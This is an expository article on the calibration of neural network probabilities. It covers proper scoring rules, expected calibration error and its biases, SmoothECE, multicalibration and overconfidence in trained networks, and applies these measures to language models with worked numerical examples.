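# Calibration of neural network probabilities, and its limits for language models

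## What does it mean for a predicted probability to be calibrated?

Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the forecast events happen. If a weather service gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, and rain falls on about eighty of them, its 80% forecasts are calibrated. The idea is older than machine learning and comes from meteorology. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table that Hallenbeck published in 1920, with 123 rain forecasts sorted by their stated probability. Fifteen of them lay between 40 and 49%, and rain followed eight of those, or 53%, so the forecasts in that range were somewhat low. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because a single dry day after an 80% forecast is very little evidence about the forecaster.

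The same check applies to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks: layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, class k receives

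exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It ensures only that the outputs are positive and sum to one, not that they match how often each class is correct. Doubling all three logits keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier gives the same answer, but it raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87. At most one of these two probabilities can match how often such answers are right.

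The probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. Nobody can verify this exactly from a finite sample, because confidence is continuous and two answers rarely have the same value. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups to get the expected calibration error.

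### A hundred yes/no questions

Three people predict the answers to the same hundred yes/no questions, fifty of which have the answer yes. Ann gives every question a 0.5 probability of yes. She is perfectly calibrated, but her predictions don't help distinguish the yes questions from the no questions. Ben gives 0.9 to fifty questions, 45 of which have the answer yes, and 0.1 to the other fifty, five of which do. He is also perfectly calibrated. Cara splits the questions as Ben does but gives them probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, so she is miscalibrated.

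A common way to grade forecasts goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a yes counted as 1 and a no as 0. Lower is better. Ann scores 0.25 because she is off by 0.5 on every question. Ben is off by 0.1 on ninety questions and by 0.9 on ten, so he scores 0.09. Cara is exactly right on ninety questions and off by 1 on ten, so she scores 0.10.

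This example shows the differences between accuracy, ranking, sharpness and calibration, which people tend to confuse. Accuracy is the share of right answers when any probability above one half counts as a yes, and Ben and Cara both reach 90%. Ranking is whether true cases receive higher probabilities than false ones. Ben and Cara are equal on this too, because they sorted the questions identically. Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0 and 1. Cara is the sharpest of the three, but she has no evidence to justify going from 0.9 to 1. Her confidence averages 100% and her accuracy is 90%, so she is overconfident. Someone who said 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two groups would be underconfident, with the same accuracy and ranking.

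The small gap between 0.09 and 0.10 matters once somebody acts on the predictions. Suppose that acting on a false yes costs 19 times as much as missing a true one. Under the decision rule given by Silva Filho and colleagues, the threshold for acting is then 19/(19 + 1), or 0.95. Ben's 0.9 is below that, so his client doesn't act on the first fifty questions and misses 45 true cases, at a cost of 45. Cara's client acts on all fifty and makes five mistakes, at a cost of 95. With calibrated probabilities, a user can work out the right threshold from the costs alone, and change it when the costs change.

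### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score belongs to a family of grading schemes, the proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let the true probability be q and the stated one p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q
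= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first vanishes only when p = q.

Not every plausible scoring method has this property. One that fails uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference. If the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of 0.9 then receives an average penalty of 0.18, while an exaggerated forecast of 1.0 receives only 0.10. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) points out that counting wrong answers is proper but not strictly proper, because the count depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. Exaggerating a forecast therefore neither improves nor worsens a forecaster's accuracy.

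Log loss, the other strictly proper rule that matters for neural networks, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Its expected value, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), also has its only minimum at p = q. It penalises confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, Ann's log loss is 0.69 and Ben's is 0.33, while Cara's is infinite because ten times she gave probability zero to something that happened. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the usual training loss of neural networks. As Guo and colleagues note, only the true conditional probabilities minimise its expected value, so a network that fully minimised it over the whole population of cases, rather than over the finite sample used in real training, would be calibrated.

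The algebra above also shows what a Brier score is made of. Collect all the questions that received the same forecast p, and let c be the fraction of them that came true. Within that group the average score is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaged over all groups, the first part measures miscalibration. The second, which Silva Filho and colleagues call refinement loss, measures how mixed the groups remain. One can split refinement loss once more, into the variance of the outcomes as a whole minus the spread of the group frequencies c. That gives the form in which Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, states it:

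Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Cara | 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Underconfident forecaster | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. A simple relabelling of the forecasts can remove miscalibration. For example, replacing each of Cara's 1s with 0.9 and each of her 0s with 0.1 gives Ben's forecasts. No relabelling can turn Ann's forecasts into Ben's, because hers don't distinguish between the questions. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended this decomposition from squared error to strictly proper scores in general,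 for any finite number of possible outcomes.

Judging a method by its calibration alone can therefore be badly misleading. An earlier comparison of correction methods for image classifiers used only a calibration error. The winning method replaces each class's probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions, without making the results sum to one. Resin scored it again on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, averaging over seven networks. The miscalibration term, multiplied by 100, fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but discrimination also fell, from 0.702 to 0.128, and accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%.

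### More than two classes

A two-class classifier has only one probability to check, but when there are more classes, "calibrated" has at least three meanings, and papers do not always make clear which one they use.

The formula of Guo and colleagues covers only the top answer and is usually called confidence calibration. For a prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) explains, it means that top answers given with 40% confidence are right 40% of the time in the long run. It places no requirement on the two 0.3s. Class-wise calibration checks each class separately. Among all cases where class i received probability s, whatever its rank, a fraction s must belong to class i. Multiclass calibration checks the whole list of probabilities at once. Among all cases that received the list (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the three classes must occur in those proportions.

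Multiclass calibration implies both class-wise and confidence calibration, but neither of them implies multiclass calibration. Class-wise calibration is usually more demanding than confidence calibration, though it does not imply it. Silva Filho and colleagues construct forty cases in which each class is calibrated on its own, but the twenty top answers with confidence 0.4 are right only seven times, or 35%. This happens because the class-wise check pools cases where a class came first with probability 0.4 and cases where it came second with 0.4, so errors in one set offset errors in the other.

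The kind of calibration needed depends on how the probabilities will be used. Suppose a program reads scans and outputs 0.7 for harmless, 0.2 for inflamed and 0.1 for cancer. If 70% of such scans are harmless, the top answer is calibrated, even if a quarter of them show cancer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes the general point that the full list of probabilities matters when an unlikely outcome has severe consequences. But calibration of the full list is harder to check. According to *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024), the number of examples needed to tell a fully calibrated predictor from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes. The test is manageable for a few classes but infeasible for a language model, which chooses from tens of thousands of options. This is one reason why most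 published results concern the top answer.

### Missing knowledge and uncertainty in the world

Even when the full list of probabilities is calibrated, a forecaster's answers to individual questions can be far from the best available. Ann passes every version of the test, but she gives 0.5 on every question, where Ben could justify 0.9 or 0.1.

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data itself. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. Each reading differs a little, and another reading is as noisy as the last. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. The same work gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat, which fails on many cats but would improve with more pictures of them.

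Calibration alone cannot show whether a prediction is uncertain because the case is ambiguous or because the model fails to distinguish clear cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this figure may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. The 50% is calibrated in both situations because half of the patients end up in a cast. Labels from a second, independent doctor would reveal the difference, since the two doctors would disagree half the time if the scans were ambiguous and never if they were clear. But ordinary test sets have only one label per case, and some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once.

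A small example from Silva Filho and colleagues, with ten cases in three classes, shows how large these parts can be. The model's average Brier score is 0.71, on a version of the score that adds up the squared errors of all classes and runs from 0 to 2. Perfect recalibration would lower the score by 0.19, and the best possible model with the same inputs would lower it by 0.26. The difference of 0.07 is due to knowledge the model lacks, which no adjustment of its probabilities can supply. No model could remove the other 0.45 given those inputs.

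The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as pure chance until someone measures the coin's motion and shows that the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that accepted definitions contradict each other. Suppose a learner is sure that an event has probability either 0 or 1 but doesn't know which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left. The distinction is still useful for asking whether someone could know better than a stated probability, but a number presented as a measure of only one kind of uncertainty deserves some suspicion.

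### Language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to continuations of a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns these logits into next-token probabilities. A program generates text by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Before the softmax, the program can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature, which flattens the probabilities if it is above one and sharpens them if it is below one.

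At each step, then, a language model is an ordinary classifier with a very large number of classes. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) starts from this view. Everything above applies unchanged to a multiple-choice question whose answer is a single letter. Longer answers are harder because the same answer can be written as many strings, each with its own probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Asked for the capital of France, a model may produce "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and training does not group these strings as one answer. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) gives the example "this sticker can be placed here", where "put" or "attached" would do as well as "placed", but standard training counts only the word in the text as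 right.

It is also ambiguous what such a model is unsure about. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use "confidence" to mean the probability that one specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" to mean how widely a model's probabilities spread over all possible answers. A model asked to name a river in France may have high uncertainty because it spreads its probability over a dozen names, even though all of them are correct.

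The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs according to human preferences or whether an answer in mathematics or code is correct. Some of this training produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The change of stage matters for calibration because the training objective also changes. Pre-training minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, so it pushes next-token probabilities towards the frequencies found in text. A reward for a correct or well-liked answer does not score the model's probabilities, so a right answer gets the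 same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

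## How is calibration measured, and what do the measures miss?

Hallenbeck's 1920 table grouped rain forecasts by their probability, a method most researchers still use. Meteorologists later plotted such tables as reliability diagrams, and *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces these diagrams from weather forecasting into machine learning. Each group, or bin, is one point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may come from three predictions or three thousand.

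### Expected and maximum calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With N predictions in total and n_b of them in bin b,

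ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin and conf(b) is its average confidence. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap,

MCE = max_b |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

which is 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* is a recent example of why both are useful. That 2026 study had language models fill gaps in proofs and state how confident they were. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by only 0.05 at its highest confidence level but by 0.22 in its worst bin. For almost all the models, the worst bins were the ones with high or very high confidence, where a user is most likely to accept an answer unchecked.

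Merging the bins at 0.75 and 0.55 gives one bin of 50 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.67 and 33 correct. The gap between its confidence and accuracy is only 0.01. ECE falls to 0.08 even though the model hasn't changed, because overconfidence at 0.75 now cancels underconfidence at 0.55.

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) warn in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that such cancellation makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE means better calibration. Pooling different classes has a similar effect. In one of their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a correction method cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error measured class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

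### Too few bins or too many

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, given unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also construct a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49, because the model's probabilities in every bin are far too high half the time and far too low the other half, and these errors cancel. For an ImageNet classifier they had already recalibrated, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

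With limited data, using many bins causes the opposite problem. ECE averages the absolute sizes of the gaps, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the model in the table were perfectly calibrated and answered another hundred questions with the same confidences, its ECE would still average about 0.05. A perfectly calibrated group of twenty answers at 0.55 would have an average gap of 0.09, so the observed gap of 0.05 in that row is no evidence of underconfidence. The 0.15 gap among the fifty most confident answers is far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

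Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to measure the bias in expected calibration error (ECE). They gave an artificial model the spread of confidences of a real image classifier, made it perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE on a million samples of 200 predictions each. ECE was systematically well above zero, even though the true error was zero. A separate simulation tested how much data it takes to detect real miscalibration. Detecting an error of two percentage points required more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable.

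These biases can change which model or method looks best. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing only the number of bins can reverse the order of two predictors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the ranking of individual models depends on the variant of ECE, though the broad relationships between model families stayed much the same. A large difference in ECE is therefore more trustworthy than a model's rank.

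Several modified measures keep the basic idea. Bins can hold equal numbers of predictions instead of covering equal ranges of confidence, which Roelofs and colleagues found consistently less biased. A debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, estimates how much of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy is due to chance and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues also propose increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) uses no bins and compares predictions with neighbouring confidence ranks.

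### Why exact ECE jumps

Even with unlimited data and infinitely fine bins, ECE would not be a good measure, because a tiny change in forecasts can change it greatly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a two-case example. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and a filter gives every email a 0.5 probability of being spam. The filter is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. If its output changes to 0.501 for spam and 0.499 for everything else, no forecast moves by more than 0.001, but ECE rises to 0.499 because every email at 0.501 is spam and no email at 0.499 is.

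Whether binning hides the jump depends on where the bin boundaries lie. Fifteen equal-width bins put both values in the middle bin, giving an ECE of zero, while ten bins separate them at 0.5, giving an ECE of 0.499. Neural networks are prone to this problem because they give almost every input a slightly different confidence.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose to ask instead how far the predictions would have to move to become calibrated. For a model f, they define the distance from calibration as

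dCE(f) = the smallest possible average of |f(x) − g(x)|,

where g ranges over all perfectly calibrated models. The altered spam filter is at most 0.001 from calibration, because moving every forecast back to 0.5 makes it calibrated. As *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains, this measure cannot jump: if the predictions change by some small amount on average, the distance changes by no more than that amount.

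For the hundred predictions in the table, the distance is between 0.08 and 0.10. Calibrated confidences must average 0.73, the overall accuracy, while the model's confidences average 0.81, so they must change by at least 0.08 on average. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin achieves calibration and changes the confidences by 0.10 on average, which is the ECE. In general, ECE is an upper bound on the distance, so a small exact ECE shows that the predictions are close to calibrated, but a large one can occur even when they are close.

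The calibration distance has a sound definition but is hard to compute. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases almost certainly does not exist. The distance also depends on the inputs, whereas calibration tests normally use only predictions and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues show that predictions and outcomes alone cannot determine the distance more closely than to within a square. Two cases that look identical in this data may have distances of roughly 0.1 and its square, 0.01.

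### SmoothECE, step by step

SmoothECE, the measure that Błasiok and Nakkiran built on this theory, replaces bins with gradual averaging. It takes four steps:

1. For each prediction, subtract the confidence from the outcome. A right answer at 0.95 gives +0.05 and a wrong one gives −0.95.
2. Spread each of these differences along the confidence scale with a bell curve of width σ, centred on the prediction's confidence, and average all the curves. Fold back any part of a curve that would run past 0 or 1.
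3. Measure the total area between the resulting curve and zero, counting areas below zero as positive. Call this E(σ).
4. Find the width at which E(σ) = σ. That number is the SmoothECE.

The last step works because a wider curve mixes more differences of opposite sign, so E(σ) never rises as σ grows and equals σ at exactly one point. A computer finds that point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The user therefore doesn't have to choose a setting, as they would with bins. The altered spam filter has a SmoothECE of about 0.02, compared with an exact ECE of 0.499.

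Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that

½ · dCE ≤ SmoothECE ≤ 2 · √dCE,

so one is close to zero exactly when the other is. But they are not the same number: the filter's 0.02 is still at least twenty times its distance from calibration. The same smoothing also gives a reliability diagram with a continuous line instead of bars. Anyone comparing published figures should check the definition, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists another measure called Smooth ECE, which uses a fixed width of 0.01. Researchers who need to keep bins can follow Błasiok and colleagues' advice to shift all the boundaries by the same random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which turns it into an upper bound on the distance.

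### A constant confidence can score zero

A better estimate of calibration error still doesn't show whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model in the table reported 0.73 for every answer, its ECE and SmoothECE would both be zero, but its confidence would be as uninformative as Ann's constant 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about the probabilities that language models write out.

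The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is constant and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The model in the table scores 0.60, so its confidence is a weak guide to which answers are right. AUROC cannot replace ECE because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a model could raise all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC.

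Real correction methods can come close to the constant forecast, giving every question nearly the same confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) tested methods that divide a language model's logits by a fitted temperature. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, high enough to lower confidence on every question towards the average accuracy. The methods' ECE became competitive with that of the best methods, but their AUROC remained poor.

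In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) evaluated up to 20 language models in a benchmark of 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions. Some models gave nearly the same confidence to every answer. If that value is near the model's average accuracy, ECE is low even though no confidence threshold can separate good answers from bad ones. They therefore show ECE alongside a reliability diagram shaded by the number of answers in each bin.

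### Opposite errors in different groups

A bank's model gives each of 200 loan applicants a 70% chance of repaying, and 140 of them repay. The forecasts are calibrated overall. Suppose half of the applicants live in a city, where 80 out of 100 repay, and half in the countryside, where 60 out of 100 do. The forecast is then ten percentage points too low for city applicants and ten too high for rural ones, yet ECE and SmoothECE are both zero.

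Checking the two groups separately would reveal this, but checking only a few large groups can miss errors within them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. The forecasts are calibrated for the group as a whole, yet applicants who are very likely to repay get the same low figure as the rest of the group. Requiring calibration in every conceivable subgroup would prevent this, but would also require essentially perfect predictions.

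Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of a large family of groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data, for example every combination of four recorded attributes. The groups may overlap, but each must contain a minimum share of the population. Among the cases in a group that receive forecast v, the average outcome must be within a small tolerance of v. This must hold for every group and every value of v, apart from a small fraction of cases.

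The training method repeatedly corrects forecasts that are off within some group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it can be applied to any existing model without increasing its squared error, so protecting the subgroups need not reduce accuracy. Data and computing time are the harder constraints. In their basic analysis, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance requires 64 times as many examples. They improve on that figure, but for rich families of groups, finding a miscalibrated one can still be computationally hard.

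The groups can also be kinds of question. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A test that mixes hard and easy tasks can make a model look better calibrated than it is on either kind, and the measured calibration changes with the proportion of each.

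### Confidence that ignores the answer

Confidence scores can have good calibration and a good AUROC without helping to choose among several answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, demonstrate this with a simulation. Each question has its own probability of a right answer, anywhere from 0 to 1, and a simulated model answers it ten times. A scoring method that assigns this probability to all ten answers, regardless of their content, reaches an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. The scores separate easy questions from hard ones very well, but they can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question because all ten get the same score.

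They then tested ten real methods of estimating confidence, with eleven language models and four sets of factual questions. For each question they sampled ten answers and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify which ones meant the same. Their sensitivity score compares the difference in confidence between answers with different meanings to the difference between rewordings of the same answer. Most methods scored very low. On a set of science questions, a method that estimated confidence from the model's internal state before it had written an answer had an ECE of 0.06, among the better results, but a sensitivity of 0.00. Another method, which used the internal state at the end of the answer, had a worse ECE, 0.15, but a sensitivity of 0.21.

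High sensitivity is not always good, because the score counts any difference in confidence, even when the wrong answer gets the higher number. Also, 5% may be the right confidence for two different wrong answers. The test is most relevant when a program must choose between candidate answers. The older measures are mostly sufficient for a system that gives one answer per question and only has to decide when to ask a person for help.

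### Which measures to report together

The hundred predictions from the beginning show why a single number is not enough. The answers are the same in every row below, with 73 of them right, and only the confidences differ.

| Confidences | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | +0.08 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Inflated: each 0.05 higher | +0.13 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.214 |
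| Constant: 0.73 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.197 |
| Corrected: 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.191 |

ECE does not distinguish the constant confidences from the corrected ones, and AUROC does not distinguish the inflated ones from the corrected ones. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, ranks the corrected confidences best. But it also ranks the constant confidences above the original ones, even though the original ones contain some information about which answers are right and need only a simple correction.

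A sensible minimum is therefore accuracy, the Brier score, AUROC and a calibration error, preferably SmoothECE or a debiased ECE with equally filled bins. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses the Brier score, AUROC and SmoothECE. A reliability diagram should accompany these measures, with the number of predictions at each confidence, to show which confidences are miscalibrated and whether the predictions are concentrated at a few values. Average confidence minus accuracy shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE and the Brier score don't show.

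*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of fifteen language models, shows why the direction of miscalibration matters. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score, 0.103, but the signed gaps show that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so its confidence still needs correction. The paper also concludes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, but a tie to three decimals on 200 questions is weak support for that. Any such comparison needs an error range, which can be estimated by recomputing each measure on many random resamples of the questions. If the comparison covers different groups of people or kinds of question, it should include the same figures for each group, with enough cases in each to tell a real gap from chance.

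## Why are some trained networks overconfident?

Neural networks usually train on log loss, a proper scoring rule, so one might expect them to be calibrated, and early ones often were. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten learning methods and found neural networks among the best calibrated before any correction. They trained each method on 4,000 cases from each of eight yes/no problems, including letter recognition and medical data. The networks' reliability diagrams stayed close to the diagonal, and a correction seemed to help a little on only one problem. But Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained networks of many sizes and plotted only the best-calibrated model for each problem, so the diagrams make the networks look somewhat better calibrated than they typically were.

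Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that modern image classifiers were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer image network called a ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the other image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4 and 10%.

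### Overfitting the probabilities

Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to training that continues after a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. The number of training errors can hardly fall any further, but log loss can keep falling as the probability of each right class approaches one. Scaling up the logits is enough to raise these probabilities, and it doesn't change any of the network's answers. On new data, where some answers are wrong, the extra confidence adds more to the loss on wrong answers than it removes from the loss on right ones.

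A yes/no classifier might be right on all its training examples and on 80% of new ones, while giving every answer the same confidence.

| Confidence | Log loss on training data | Log loss on new data | Confidence minus accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.545 | +0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.929 | +0.19 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.382 | +0.20 |

Training lowers the loss in the second column, so it moves the classifier down the table, even though the top row is best for new data.

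Guo and colleagues saw this happen in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate after 250 passes through the data, test error and log loss both dropped immediately. Log loss then rose during the rest of training, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as its answers became more accurate, so choosing the final network by accuracy alone means choosing one with worse probabilities.

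Guo and colleagues also varied four features of the networks. ECE grew substantially when they added layers to a ResNet or made its layers wider. With batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training more stable, a six-layer network was slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration improved with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept improving well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. The researchers write that they "cannot claim causality" for these patterns. The depth, width and weight decay results all come from ResNets, so they are weak evidence about other designs.

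### Fresh examples and repeated ones

If overconfidence comes from fitting the same examples repeatedly, a network that sees each example only once should not become overconfident. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, using the cars and trucks from a collection of five million synthetic images. One network trained once on each of a million images, and another trained a hundred times on each of 10,000, so both processed the same number. The first network's test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout training, even while the network was still making many mistakes. Test ECE for the second network was equally low at first, but began to rise towards the test error after about a thousand training steps.

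Carrell and colleagues split the calibration error on test data into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

In the experiments, training ECE was close to zero for every network design, whether or not the network had fitted its training data well. The difference between test ECE and training ECE was never larger than the difference between test error and training error. If both patterns hold, a network that does about as well on new data as on its training data must be well calibrated. The researchers present these patterns as experimental regularities and expect exceptions.

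The difference between training and test error only sets an upper limit on ECE. A network reaches this limit if it fits its training data perfectly and gives every answer a confidence of 1, because its ECE is then one minus its accuracy, which is its test error. But another network with the same test error could have a much lower ECE. In Guo and colleagues' training run, the test error fell while the probabilities got worse, so the limit can't fully explain overconfidence. How long training continues after the network has fitted the data also matters.

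Theory supports this in a simpler case. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The model has more weights than training examples, and the labels are noisy. If training stops at a suitable point, calibration error approaches zero as the number of training examples grows. If training continues toward convergence, calibration is poor and log loss on new data grows without limit, though the model may still classify well.

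A network with many weights need not be overconfident. In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, which is simple enough to solve exactly. They found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when training settles on a single set of weights. Averaging the predictions over many plausible sets of weights gave good calibration even in very large networks, but also more errors.

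### Newer image classifiers

The trend Guo and colleagues saw, of calibration worsening as accuracy improved, did not last. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and altered versions of it. Several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others, and MLP-Mixers, which also work on patches. Unlike ResNets, neither uses convolution, which scans an image with small filters.

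Within most families, the larger models still had a slightly higher ECE but made fewer mistakes. The largest Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for a smaller one. For a system that can refer doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost, the larger model was the better choice at every cost tested. The direction of this pattern is uncertain, though, because among the ResNets the relation between accuracy and ECE reversed when the number of bins changed.

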